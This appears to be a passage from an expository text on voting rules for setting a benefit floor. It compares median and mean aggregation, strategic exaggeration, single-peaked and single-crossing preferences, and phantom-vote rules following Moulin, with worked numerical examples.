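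Stiglitz (1974), in *The demand for education in public and private school systems*, noted that when preferences have a valley, there may be no level of public education that beats every other level in a majority vote. But Glomm and Ravikumar, in *Opting out of publicly provided services*, give conditions under which a majority winner exists even though preferences over the tax rate are not single-peaked. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, distinguish two cases. In one, a winner always exists, and the voter with the median income is decisive. For the other, they derive a condition that any winner must meet.

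*On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers* (Epple and Romano, 2012) describes an unusual coalition. In its calculations with realistic figures, the poorest households, who use public schools, side with rich households, who use private ones. Both want lower taxes and less public spending, while an equally large group of middle-income households wants more. An office that knew only people's incomes and assumed that support for spending rises or falls steadily with income would get these preferences wrong.

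### Majority cycles and false answers

One person whose preferences have a valley can be enough to create a majority cycle. Suppose three people vote on floors of 0, 20 and 40. The first is the recipient with 30 units, who ranks them 40, 0, 20. The second is the richest recipient, who would end up with 250, 247.4 and 230.8 units under those floors and so ranks them 0, 20, 40. The third is an outsider who thinks 20 is right and prefers a floor that is too high to one that is too low, and so ranks them 20, 40, 0.

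The two recipients vote for 0 over 20. The richest recipient and the outsider vote for 20 over 40. The outsider and the recipient with 30 units vote for 40 over 0. Whichever floor the group adopts, two of the three people prefer the same alternative, so Galton's reason for choosing the median no longer applies. If the group votes on two floors and then votes between the winner and the third, the chair can produce any of the three results by choosing the first pair.

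The median also no longer prevents people from gaining by misstating their ideal values. If all three answer truthfully, the median is 20, the worst result for the recipient with 30 units. If that recipient says 0 instead of 40, the median is 0, which they prefer to 20.

The same can happen in the group of seven. Suppose the recipient with 30 units replaces the person who wants 90. On the full scale, this recipient's ideal floor is 100, the highest possible. If they report 100, the median is still 20 and they end up with 29.7 units. If they report 0, meaning no floor, the ranking becomes 0, 10, 12, 15, 20, 50, 60. The median of 15 leaves the division unchanged, so they keep all 30 units.

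That gain is tiny, though the poorest recipient loses five units. Both amounts are larger if the newcomer is the recipient with 75 units and the person who wanted 20 now wants 50. An honest answer of 100 then makes the median 50 and leaves this recipient with 65.9 units. An answer of 0 makes the median 15, so this recipient keeps 75 units, while the poorest recipient gets 15 instead of 50. To be sure of gaining, the recipient has to know roughly what the others will say. If the middle two of the other six answers were 60 and 90, an answer of 0 would lower the floor from 90 to 60 and leave this recipient with 62.6 units instead of 90.

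### Ordering people instead of values

The five recipients would not have a majority cycle if they voted among themselves, even though three of them have valleys in their preferences. Between any two floors, a recipient prefers the higher one exactly when it is more than they would receive under the lower one. Richer recipients never end up with less than poorer ones, so if one recipient supports the higher floor, every poorer recipient does too.

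This pattern is an example of *single-crossing* preferences. Preferences are single-crossing if people can be ordered, for example from poorest to richest, so that for any two values, everyone who prefers the higher one is at one end and everyone who prefers the lower one is at the other. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, illustrates this with income tax. If a moderately rich person prefers a high tax rate to a lower one, a poorer person, who benefits more from redistribution, must prefer it too. The condition restricts how people's rankings relate to one another, not the shape of any one ranking, so a person's ranking can still have valleys.

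With an odd number of people, the majority's ranking is the same as that of the person in the middle of this order. For any two values, everyone on one side of the middle person agrees with them, and together they form a majority. Among the five recipients, the middle person has 75 units and would receive 100 units at a floor of 100, 80 at a floor of 80, 75 at a floor of 0 and 65.9 at a floor of 50. A majority therefore prefers a floor of 100, followed by 80, 0 and 50.

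The majority's choice can still change sharply when some floors are ruled out. If a law capped floors at 70, the recipient with 75 units would do best with no floor, so the majority's choice would fall from 100 to 0. Someone with a single peak at 100 would instead choose 70, the closest floor allowed.

On the scale with eleven values, a single-crossing group can contain at most 56 different rankings, compared with 1,024 for a single-peaked group. Neither condition implies the other. A group that includes both recipients and outsiders may satisfy neither, as the cycle over 0, 20 and 40 shows.

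Saporiti proved that the median remains strategy-proof when everyone's ranking comes from a known set of single-crossing preferences. The same is true if the office adds fixed numbers, called phantom votes, to the answers before taking the median, but only if each number could be somebody's ideal value. With single-peaked preferences, the office could put the phantom votes anywhere.

His counterexample can be restated with floors. Three people rank the floors, from best to worst, as 0, 20, 40; 0, 40, 20; and 40, 20, 0. The office adds phantom votes of 20 and 40, although no permitted ranking puts 20 first. If everyone reports their favorite honestly, the votes are 0, 0, 20, 40 and 40, and the median is 20. The second person prefers 40 to 20, so they can do better by reporting 40, which raises the median to 40.

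### How much each rule can tolerate

Whether a valley matters also depends on the rule. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) identifies, for each rule of the median type, the largest set of preferences for which that rule is strategy-proof. That set depends on which results are still possible after someone has stated their ideal value. If everyone has some power at every point on the scale, the rule is strategy-proof exactly when everyone prefers each of these possible results to any value further from their peak on the same side.

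For the median of an odd number of answers, three or more, this condition becomes ordinary single-peakedness, so preferences can't have valleys. This is because the other people can make any value the result by all stating it. The same reasoning applies to every quantile rule except those that pick the lowest or highest answer.

If the floor is the lowest answer, a person who says 50 knows the result will be at most 50. They have to prefer 40 to 30, but their ranking of floors above 50 can have any shape. If the floor is the highest answer, only the values above the peak need to be in order. The recipients with 30 and 75 units have their peak at 100, so their valleys wouldn't matter under this rule. The recipient with 130 units would still be a problem, because they want no floor, but if someone else asked for 84, they would do better to ask for 100. Both rules tolerate some valleys, but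 they have the serious drawback of letting one person set the floor for everyone.

An example from Barberà and colleagues with two people and four values shows how easily an earlier, looser condition fails. The rule picks the higher of the two answers, except that both people have to ask for the highest value to get it. One person asks for the lowest value. The other likes the highest best, then the lowest, then the second-lowest, then the second-highest. If the other person answers honestly, the rule picks the second-highest value, their least favorite. If they ask for the lowest instead, they get their second choice.

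Another approach treats people with valleys separately. A preference is *single-dipped* if it has one worst value and improves steadily in both directions, as it roughly does for the three recipients in the middle. In *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024) cite proofs that if anyone may have either kind of preference, a strategy-proof rule with more than two possible results must be a dictatorship. They show that non-dictatorial rules can be strategy-proof if the office knows which kind each person has. The single-peaked people's answers must narrow the choice to one value or two neighbouring ones, and the single-dipped people can at most influence the choice between those two. In *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, Gallo (2024) describes the versions that treat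 everyone of the same type alike. These use a median with fixed values, followed where necessary by a vote with a separate quota for each type.

An office that knows everyone's starting share could sort recipients in this way, but those whose preferences have a valley would then have very little say. On a scale in steps of ten, they could at most help decide between two neighbouring values, such as 20 and 30. On a continuous scale, no two values are neighbours, so these recipients would have no influence.

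### Second choices and worst choices

Elkind and colleagues cite five studies of elections, from 1970 to 1998, that suggest majority cycles are rare. This is weak, indirect support for single-peaked preferences over floors and caps, because a group can have many valleys and no cycle, as the five recipients do. The floors in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments don't settle the matter either, since we can't infer from one figure per group how its members ranked the alternatives. Epple and Romano refer to evidence for single-crossing, but it is about schools. The studies support their assumption that, among households using public schools, those with higher incomes will accept a larger tax increase for better schools.

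A survey could test for single peaks by asking for a second choice. If a person's preferences have a single peak, their second choice must be next to their first. On a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, someone whose first choice is 50 must name 40 or 60 next. A person who picked a second choice at random would do this only one time in five, so a high pass rate would be evidence of single peaks. The survey shouldn't determine the actual floor, because people who have a reason to misstate their first choice may also have a reason to misstate their second.

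The question would identify the household that prefers generous public schools, then none, then mediocre ones, if the household had to choose among a few widely spaced levels. But if floors were offered in steps of ten, it would not identify any of the three recipients whose preferences have valleys. The recipient with 30 units would name 100 and then 90, as would someone with a single peak at 100. Offering only 0, 20 and 40 would reveal this recipient's valley, because the second choice would be 0, but not that of the recipient with 75 units, who prefers 0, then 20, then 40.

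It is therefore better to ask people for their worst floor as well. A single-peaked person's worst value is always at one end of the scale, whereas the recipients with 30, 75 and 130 units would name 20, 60 and 80. Comparing recipients with people who have nothing at stake would also help show what causes the valleys. If the cause is self-interest, recipients should tend to name a worst floor near the point where they would stop paying for the floor and start benefiting from it.

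## Why averaging rewards exaggeration

In the example of seven floors, the mean of the honest answers is 36.7, which is too low for the person whose ideal floor is 50. If this person answers 100 instead, the sum rises from 257 to 307 and the mean rises to 43.9. The floor is then about 6 points below their ideal instead of 13.

Their best answer depends only on the total of the other answers. Suppose *n* people answer on a scale from 0 to 100, one of them has the ideal value *p*, and the others' answers add up to *S*. The mean is exactly *p* if this person answers

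np − S.

If that number is below 0, the best answer is 0, and if it is above 100, the best answer is 100. For the person who wants 50, the number is 7 × 50 − 207 = 143, so their best answer is 100. For the person who wants 20, it is 7 × 20 − 237 = −97, so their best answer is 0, which lowers the mean to 33.9.

People don't need to know much about the other answers to do this. The person who wants 50 does best by answering 100 if the others average less than 41.7, and 0 if they average more than 58.3. An honest 50 is best only if the others average exactly 50. In a group of 1,000, an answer between 0 and 100 is best only if the others average between 49.95 and 50.05. So nearly everyone in a large group does best with 0 or 100, and only has to guess whether the mean will be above or below their ideal value.

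### When everyone exaggerates

If all seven people reason this way, four answer 0 and three answer 100, so the mean is 300/7, or 42.9. The people who want 10, 12, 15 and 20 consider this too high, and those who want 50, 60 and 90 consider it too low, but they have all already given the most extreme answer allowed in their direction. These answers are an *equilibrium*, meaning that no one gains by changing only their own answer.

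Renault and Trannoy proved that if preferences are single-peaked, averaging always has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives the same result, *y*. In equilibrium, anyone whose ideal value is above *y* must answer 100, because otherwise they could bring the mean closer to their ideal by raising their answer a little. For the same reason, anyone whose ideal value is below *y* must answer 0. Only a person whose ideal value is exactly *y* can answer anything in between, and if everyone has a different ideal value, at most one person can be in that position.

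If one equilibrium has the result *y*, a second can't have a higher result *z*. Everyone who answers more than 0 in the second equilibrium has an ideal value of at least *z*. Since *z* is above *y*, all of these people answer 100 in the first. So nobody's answer is lower in the first equilibrium than in the second, and the mean can't be lower either.

Renault and Trannoy find the result by starting with the person who has the highest ideal value and working downwards. If only the person who wants 90 answers 100 and everyone else answers 0, the mean is 14.3. That is too low for the person who wants 60, so they also answer 100, and the mean rises to 28.6. That is still too low for the person who wants 50, so they answer 100 too, and the mean rises to 42.9. The next person wants only 20, so the process stops.

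If the third person wanted 40 instead of 50, answering 100 would raise the mean above 40, so they would answer 80 and get a floor of exactly 40. If the fourth person wanted 40 too, the two of them could split the 80 points in any way and the floor would still be 40.

Renault and Trannoy (2011) point out in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that no group can gain by changing its answers together either, which makes the equilibrium a *strong equilibrium*. If all members of a group want a higher floor, they already answer 100, and if they all want a lower one, they already answer 0.

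The office that collects these four zeros and three hundreds can tell who wants a floor above 42.9 and who wants one below it, but not how far above or below. It can't work out the honest mean, and it can't switch to the median afterwards, because the median of these answers is 0.

### Honest people lose

The floor also depends on who exaggerates. If only the three people who want a high floor exaggerate, the mean is 357/7, or 51. If only the four who want a low floor do, it is 200/7, or about 28.6.

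| | High camp honest | High camp answers 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Low camp honest** | 36.7 | 51.0 |
| **Low camp answers 0** | 28.6 | 42.9 |

Each camp does better by exaggerating, whatever the other camp does. The opinions are the same in all four cases, but the poorest recipient gets anything from 28.6 to 51 units. Averaging therefore favors people who understand the rule and are willing to exaggerate over those who answer the question as asked.

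The floor is higher when everyone exaggerates than when everyone is honest, even though the low camp is larger. The low camp's honest answers are already close to 0, so exaggerating can take only 57 points off the sum, while the high camp can add 100. The person who wants 50 can raise the mean by 7.1 points, but the person who wants 90 can raise it by only 1.4.

Renault and Trannoy describe this as a general pattern. People whose ideal values are far from the ends of the scale have the most room to exaggerate. If most people want a low floor, those who want a higher one tend to have more room to exaggerate upward than the others have to exaggerate downward, so exaggeration usually raises the floor. If most people want a high floor, exaggeration usually lowers it.

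### The permitted range

Since most people answer at one end of the scale, the result depends on where the scale ends. Suppose the form accepts answers up to 200. The people who want 60 and 90 answer 200 and everyone else answers 0, so the mean is 400/7, or 57.1. The person who wants 50 now finds the floor too high and switches from the highest possible answer to the lowest. No division of the 500 units can satisfy a floor of 200, but the office might not notice the problem with the form, because a floor of 57.1 is feasible.

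| Permitted answers | Equilibrium answers, from lowest to highest ideal value | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 50, 50, 50 | 21.4 |
| 0 to 80 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 80, 80, 80 | 34.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 42.9 |
| 0 to 200 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 200, 200 | 57.1 |
| 20 to 100 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 70, 100, 100 | 50.0 |

With all of these forms, the median of the honest answers would be 20.

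Renault and Trannoy show that if everyone's vote has equal weight, the equilibrium under averaging lies between the median ideal value and the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the floor therefore ends up between 20 and 50. On a scale from 0 to 200, it could be as high as 100. Whoever designs the form chooses this midpoint, usually without thinking of it as a decision about fairness.

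Some governments deliberately restrict the range of permitted answers. Spain and Italy, for example, let taxpayers direct only a small part of their income tax to the Catholic Church. Renault and Trannoy argue that such a limit can stop a few people with extreme views from pulling the result too far, even for others on their own side. Suppose 54 percent of a large group want a floor of 5, 24 percent want 10 and 22 percent want 90. The median is 5. Under averaging with answers up to 100, the last group alone pulls the floor up to 22. The people who want 10 would prefer a floor of 5 to one of 22 if they judge by distance. If the highest permitted answer were 40, the floor would be exactly 10.

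But the office would need to know roughly what people want before it could choose a good limit. If it allowed answers only up to 4, the floor would be 4 even though everyone wants at least 5. The office could instead drop the highest and lowest answers before averaging, but this creates incentives of its own.

### Large groups

One defence of averaging is that one person barely affects the result in a large group. In a survey of 1,000 people, nobody can move the mean by more than 0.1 points. In *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004) call a rule threshold strategy-proof if, in a large enough group, no one can gain more than a limited amount by misstating their ideal value. They show that a rule that treats everyone alike has this property exactly when each person's influence falls towards zero as the group grows.

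They also show that, among these rules, only the mean achieves threshold strategy-proofness with the smallest possible number of people, if there are at least five people and the rule must adopt any value that everyone states.

It is hard to limit each person's influence on the floor more than the mean does. If all 1,000 people answer 0, the floor has to be 0, and if they all answer 100, it has to be 100. If they switch from 0 to 100 one at a time, the floor has to rise 100 points in 1,000 steps, so at least one person must move it by 0.1 points or more. Under the mean, each person moves it by exactly 0.1. Under a median that uses the lower of the middle pair, one person moves it the full 100 points and the others don't move it.

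People with little influence on the mean can still have a reason to exaggerate, because typing 100 takes no more effort than typing 20. Their small effects also add up. If the mean in a survey of 1,000 people is 15, and 50 people who want 20 answer 100 instead, the mean rises to 19. They don't have to coordinate, because each of them gains a little by exaggerating alone. A widely shared post explaining how the rule works could be enough to prompt them.

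*Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) draws a similar distinction for a population so large that no individual can affect the result. Every rule that treats people alike is then strategy-proof for individuals, but some of these rules still let groups gain by misstating their preferences. For a national survey, it is therefore more useful to ask what happens if many people exaggerate than whether one person can gain by it.

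Renault and Trannoy calculated how far the equilibrium in a large group can be from the average ideal value. Treat the scale as running from 0 to 1, and let μ be the average ideal value and *y* the equilibrium. If no single ideal value is shared by a sizeable part of the group, *y* is simply the share of people who want more than *y*, because they answer 1 and everyone else answers 0. Those people's ideal values are between *y* and 1, and the others' are between 0 and *y*. The average must therefore satisfy

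y² ≤ μ ≤ y + (1 − y)y,

which is the same as

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

If people's ideal floors average 50 on the 100-point scale, the equilibrium can be anywhere from 29.3 to 70.7. If they average 36.7, it can be anywhere from 20.4 to 60.6. These ranges don't shrink as more people answer, so even in a group of a million, where each person has almost no influence, exaggeration can still move the floor by 20 points or more.

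Renault and Trannoy add that people in a large group don't need to know one another's ideal values for this to happen. In a companion paper, they found that the equilibrium approaches the same value whether or not people have this information.

### The case for the equilibrium

Renault and Trannoy accept that people will exaggerate but don't think this rules out averaging. They suggest comparing rules by the results people actually get. If the goal is to match the average ideal value, averaging does fairly well in the example even when everyone exaggerates. The equilibrium of 42.9 is 6.1 points above the honest mean, while the median is 16.7 points below it.

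The comparison can also favour the median. Renault and Trannoy describe a large group in which 60 percent have ideal values spread evenly between 0 and 40 and the other 40 percent want exactly 40. The average ideal value is 28, the median is about 33 and the equilibrium under averaging is 40. In general, an average of 50 can occur with a median anywhere from 0 to 100, so the worst case is worse for the median. But an office that knows roughly how opinions are distributed doesn't have to plan for the worst case.

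They also defend the average as a principle. Among rules that count everyone equally, it is the only one that adopts any value everyone agrees on and leaves the result unchanged when two people change their minds by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose the person who wants 50 comes to want 40, and the person who wants 20 comes to want 30. The mean of everyone's honest answers is still 36.7, while the median rises to 30. This property is attractive if the size of a disagreement should matter. But when people exaggerate, the same two changes lower the floor from 42.9 to 40, so averaging doesn't have the property in practice.

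The equilibrium is *efficient*, meaning that no other floor would be better for someone without being worse for someone else. This is another argument for it, but efficiency is a very weak test because, with single-peaked preferences, every floor between the lowest and highest ideal values passes. In the example, that includes every floor from 10 to 90.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021) note in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* that the median can have inefficient equilibria. If all seven people answer 95, the median is 95, and no one can change it alone even though they all want less. But nobody has a reason to answer 95, since an honest answer never gives them a worse result under the median, so the advantage of averaging here is mainly theoretical.

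The argument that averaging protects minorities is more substantial. Renault and Trannoy give a condition under which it protects a minority that wants a higher value than the median, even when everyone votes strategically. The minority's share of the votes, read as a point on the scale, must lie between the median and the ideal value of the minority's middle member. In the example, the people who want 50, 60 and 90 have 42.9 percent of the votes. This is between the median of 20 and their middle member's ideal of 60, so averaging brings the floor closer to that ideal than the median does.

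However, the three people who want the lowest floors lose, as they do when everyone is honest. A minority with high ideal values can also lose. If the seven ideal values were 60, 62, 65, 70, 80, 85 and 90, the median would be 70, but the equilibrium under averaging would be 65. With equal votes, averaging pulls the result from the median towards the midpoint of the scale, so it can help only a minority whose ideal values are on that side of the median.

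If votes depend on taxes, averaging may also fail minorities because they are poor. Renault and Trannoy point out that when people direct their own taxes to the public services they prefer and the tax system is progressive, a poor minority can do worse than under majority rule.

None of these arguments depends on people exaggerating. A strategy-proof rule can produce the same 42.9 from honest answers, so an office that likes the equilibrium result can get it without rewarding people for misstating their views.

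### Do people exaggerate?

The remaining defence is that many people would rather tell the truth than gain a small advantage. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested this in an experiment where each participant voted for a quantity of a public good and the group got the mean. The experimenters assigned the participants' preferences, so they could compare each vote with what that person was supposed to want.

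Later researchers read the results differently. Renault and Trannoy report that Marchese and Montefiori didn't find strong misrepresentation, and that the outcome seemed to lie between the honest and the strategic one. Puppe and Rollmann cite the same experiment as broadly in line with the prediction of extreme voting.

These descriptions are compatible, because very different behaviour can produce the same intermediate result. Suppose only two of the seven people exaggerate, with the person who wants 20 answering 0 and the person who wants 50 answering 100. The mean is 41, which is closer to the equilibrium than to the honest mean, even though the other five people are honest. Mild exaggeration by everyone could also produce a mean of 41.

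In Puppe and Rollmann's own experiment, participants had the harder task of dividing 100 units among three projects instead of choosing one number. The researchers assigned each of 120 participants an ideal division, put them in groups of five and paid them more the closer the group's result was to their own ideal. Half of the groups used the mean and half used a version of the median. In the 288 votes that used the mean, the result never matched what honest answers would have given, and it matched the equilibrium that the researchers considered most natural only eight times.

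Both are demanding tests, since a small change in one of five answers shifts the mean. Puppe and Rollmann conclude that participants mostly voted for extremes when they could easily see which extreme was best. About 70 percent of the results under the mean were efficient, compared with 77 percent under the median. This doesn't contradict the theory for a single threshold, because averaging can have inefficient equilibria when there are three projects. But people who try to exaggerate can make mistakes, and those mistakes affect the result for the whole group.

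Some evidence also comes from France, where firms pay a training tax and can choose which schools and programmes receive it. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution even though they could divide it among several. The theory predicts this, but small firms may also do it because they care about only one school or want to avoid paperwork.

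People seem to exaggerate less when they vote on their own preferences than when experimenters assign them. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students in Karlsruhe to vote on real donations. Each group of 17 could divide 100 euros between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half of the groups used the mean and half used the median. The researchers found much less strategic voting than laboratory experiments would suggest.

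Lack of influence probably doesn't fully explain the students' honesty. Many students didn't vote, which gave more weight to those who did. In the groups that used the mean, leaving out one voter's answer would have changed the division by an average of 4.48 euros. But the students received none of the money and didn't know what the others wanted, so the experiment can't show how much of their honesty came from a dislike of lying. Welfare clients asked to set a floor for their own benefits would have a much stronger reason to exaggerate.

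Even a widespread dislike of lying doesn't make averaging safe, because that dislike may be stronger in one camp than the other. If everyone in the example were equally reluctant to exaggerate, the floor would stay close to 36.7. If only the low camp were reluctant, it would be 51. An office that relies on people's honesty therefore needs to know both how many of them are honest and whether honesty is equally common among people who want a high floor and people who want a low one, and it can't learn the latter from the answers alone.

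## Rules under which honesty is the best answer

Averaging rewards exaggeration because people can bring the floor closer to their ideal value by overstating that value. Taking the median prevents this, as long as their preferences are single-peaked and the number of answers is odd.

### What one person can change

Suppose all but one of *n* people have answered. Let L and U be the middle two of those *n* − 1 answers when ranked, with L the lower. If the last person gives an answer between L and U, that answer is the median. If they answer less than L, the median is L, and if they answer more than U, it is U. They can therefore set the floor anywhere from L to U, but not outside that range.

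An honest answer gets them the best floor in this range. If their ideal value *p* is between L and U, they get exactly *p*. If *p* is below L, they get L, and if it is above U, they get U. In both of these cases, every other floor in the range is further from *p* on the same side, so someone with a single-peaked preference likes it less. This is true whether or not the other people were honest, and whatever this person knows about them.

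In the example of seven floors, the ranges are as follows.

| Ideal value | Floors this person can bring about | Floor if they are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12 or 15 | 20 to 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 15 to 50 | 20 |
| 50, 60 or 90 | 15 to 20 | 20 |

Under the median, the person who wants 50 would like a floor above 20 but can only lower it. If they answer 100, the floor stays at 20, and if they answer 0, it falls to 15. Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, give the same reason why honesty is best under a family of median rules: people can only move the result away from their ideal value. Under the mean, the person who wants 50 can raise the floor from 36.7 to 43.9 by answering 100.

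A group of people also can't all gain by misstating their ideal values together. Raising the floor above 20 requires at least one person who wants 20 or less to give a higher answer, which leaves that person worse off. The others would have to compensate that person outside the vote.

The proof fails if the office averages the two middle answers. With the six answers 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 60, the floor is 17.5, and the person who wants 20 can raise it to exactly 20 by answering 25. If the office always uses the lower of the two middle answers, or always the higher, honesty is again the best answer.

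### Moulin's theorem

The economist Hervé Moulin found all the rules of this kind that treat everyone alike. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules that use only people's stated ideal values, and assumed that people may have any single-peaked preference. Such a rule is anonymous (it ignores who gave which answer), efficient and strategy-proof exactly when it sets the floor at

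median(x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

for some fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ₋₁. These numbers are *phantom votes*. The office chooses them in advance and then treats them like the answers of *n* − 1 additional people. A rule that is anonymous and strategy-proof but need not be efficient is the median of the *n* answers and *n* + 1 phantom votes. Both versions take the median of an odd number of values, so there is always a single middle one, even if the number of people is even.

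The theorem doesn't cover rules that also ask how strongly people feel, but Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013) show in *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* that asking would not help. In their model, people's satisfaction with each of several options depends linearly on a private trait. Among rules without lotteries or payments, the anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof ones are still medians with *n* − 1 phantom votes, which ignore how strongly people feel and what their second choices are. If claiming to feel strongly could move the floor in someone's favour, people would claim it whether or not it was true.

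Many more rules are possible if some people may count for more than others. The office then needs a fixed number for every subset of the group, which for seven people means 128 numbers instead of eight.

### Why phantom votes work

Adding phantom votes, which are answers that never change, leaves honesty the best policy. The proof for the median holds everyone else's answers fixed and doesn't depend on where they came from, so it still works when some of them are phantom votes.

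Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) explain in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* why no other anonymous rule is strategy-proof. They consider what a rule does when everyone answers either 0 or 100. Let aₖ be the floor when *k* people answer 100 and the other *n* − *k* answer 0.

Take any set of answers, and suppose a strategy-proof rule sets the floor at *c*. Someone who answered less than *c* could have answered 0 without changing the floor. If answering 0 lowered it, a person whose ideal was the original answer and who especially dislikes high floors would gain by answering 0. If answering 0 raised it, a person whose ideal was 0 would gain by giving the original answer instead. For the same reasons, anyone who answered more than *c* could have answered 100 without changing the floor.

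If nobody's answer is *c*, the office can therefore move each answer to the end of the scale on its side of *c* and still get *c*. So *c* equals aₖ, where *k* is the number of people who answered more than *c*. Those *k* answers and the *n* − *k* phantoms from aₖ₊₁ to aₙ are at least *c*, while the other *n* − *k* answers and the *k* phantoms from a₀ to aₖ₋₁ are at most *c*. That puts *n* values on each side of *c*, so *c* is the median of all 2*n* + 1 values. A similar count works if *c* is somebody's answer.

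An efficient rule must give 0 when everyone wants 0 and 100 when everyone wants 100, so a₀ is 0 and aₙ is 100. These two cancel out in the median, leaving the *n* − 1 phantom votes of Moulin's theorem.

The number aₖ is also the highest floor that *k* people can secure if they all want at least that much. The table shows these limits for four rules in a group of seven.

| Number of supporters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
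|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five of seven must agree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Evenly spread phantoms | 0 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Median with a legal minimum of 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### Requiring more than a majority

Four phantom votes at 0 and two at 100 make it harder to set a high floor. With the seven answers, the thirteen values in order are

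0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 12, 15, 20, 50, 60, 90, 100, 100,

and the median is 15. Five of the seven people want a floor of at least 15, and only four want one of at least 20, so 15 is the highest floor that five people support. In general, *m* phantoms at 100 and *n* − 1 − *m* at 0 mean that a floor needs *n* − *m* supporters. Gershkov and colleagues describe the simplest case, a choice between a reform and the status quo, where phantom votes amount to a required majority for the reform.

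All quantile rules work this way. For example, with two phantoms at 0 and four at 100, the result is the fifth-lowest answer, 50, which is the highest floor that three people support.

An office can also require more support for higher floors. For example, it might require four supporters for a floor of up to 30, five for one of up to 60, and six for anything higher. The phantom votes are then 0, 0, 0, 30, 60 and 100. With the original answers, the floor is 20, as under the plain median. If the person who wants 20 switches to 50, the floor rises only to 30, while the plain median rises to 50. Phantom votes in the middle of the scale can thus reduce the median's worst weakness, its large jumps when opinions fall into two camps.

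### Evenly spread phantoms

With phantom votes at the multiples of 100/7 from 14.3 to 85.7, the thirteen values are

10, 12, 14.3, 15, 20, 28.6, 42.9, 50, 57.1, 60, 71.4, 85.7, 90,

and the median is 42.9. This is exactly the floor that averaging produces in equilibrium, when everyone exaggerates as much as they can. The two rules agree because in both cases *k* people answering 100, with everyone else at 0, get a floor of 100*k*/7.

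With evenly spread phantoms, honest people no longer lose out to people who exaggerate. The floor is 42.9 whether neither camp exaggerates, only one does, or both do. Under averaging, it ranged from 28.6 to 51, depending on which camp exaggerated.

Under averaging, one person can move the result by at most 14.3 points. Evenly spread phantoms give the same limit, because each additional supporter raises the highest floor a group can secure by 14.3 points. If the person who wants 20 comes to want 50, the floor rises by only 7.1 points, from 42.9 to 50.

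The office can explain the rule without mentioning phantoms. A floor of 40 needs the support of at least 40 percent of the group, a floor of 70 needs at least 70 percent, and the highest floor with enough support wins. Jennings and colleagues call a rule *proportional* if, whenever everyone answers at either the top or the bottom of the scale, the result matches the share of people at the top. They prove that the rule with evenly spread phantoms is the only strategy-proof rule with this property. The rule therefore suits a group that wants minorities to have some influence in proportion to their size.

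But the meaning of "proportional" depends on the scale. If the phantoms are spread evenly from 0 to 200, the floor is 57.1 instead of 42.9. If the office asks how many units the better-off should give up, the scale runs from 0 to 180, and evenly spread phantoms give a transfer of 55 units, enough for a floor of 50. At least the office has to choose the scale openly when it sets the phantoms. Under averaging, allowing higher answers on the form can change the floor, but here it changes nothing unless the office also moves the phantoms.

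An office often doesn't know how many people will answer. Six phantoms matter a lot among seven answers but hardly at all among 700, so the number of phantoms has to grow with the group. Jennings and colleagues use a single *grading curve* to describe the rule for groups of every size. The curve gives the highest floor that each share of the group can secure. It is a straight line when the phantoms are evenly spread.

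They show that two groups that would each choose the same floor, such as 30, will always choose it when they vote together if and only if the curve is the same for all group sizes.

### A legal minimum

Suppose the law requires a floor of at least 25. The office can take the median answer and raise it to 25 if it is lower. This is equivalent to adding four phantom votes at 25 and four at 100 to the seven answers, then taking the median of all fifteen values. The median is the eighth value, which is 25 here, so the office sets the floor at 25.

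Honesty is still the best answer, even for people who want less than 25, because no answer they give can lower the floor below that. The same method works for a legal maximum if the phantoms at 100 are moved down to the highest floor the law allows.

This rule has eight phantoms instead of six because it isn't efficient on the full scale. If all seven people wanted a floor of 10, the rule would set it at 25, and everyone would prefer a lower one. The law causes this inefficiency by excluding the lower floors. Among the floors the law permits, no other would suit everyone better.

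### Choosing phantoms for welfare

The office can also choose phantom votes that make people as satisfied as possible on average. Gershkov and colleagues find these votes by noting that moving a phantom matters only when it also moves the median. The floor is aₖ only when *k* people want more than aₖ and the others want less, so the office can set each phantom to the floor that would be best in that situation.

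If people mind each point of distance equally, raising aₖ helps *k* people and hurts *n* − *k*. The office should set aₖ at 100 if *k* is more than half the group, and at 0 if it is less than half. This gives the plain median, whatever the office expects people to want. If each point too low is twice as bad as each point too high, the office should raise aₖ whenever 2*k* is more than *n* − *k*. In a group of seven, three supporters are then enough, and the result is the fifth-lowest answer.

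With squared distances, the best floor is the mean of the ideal values, so the office needs some idea of what people want before they answer. Suppose it considers all ideal values from 0 to 100 equally likely. Given that *k* people want more than *c* and the others want less, their average ideal values are expected to be (c + 100)/2 and c/2. The best *c* equals the overall expected mean:

c = [k(c + 100)/2 + (n − k)c/2] / n,

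and therefore

c = 100k/n.

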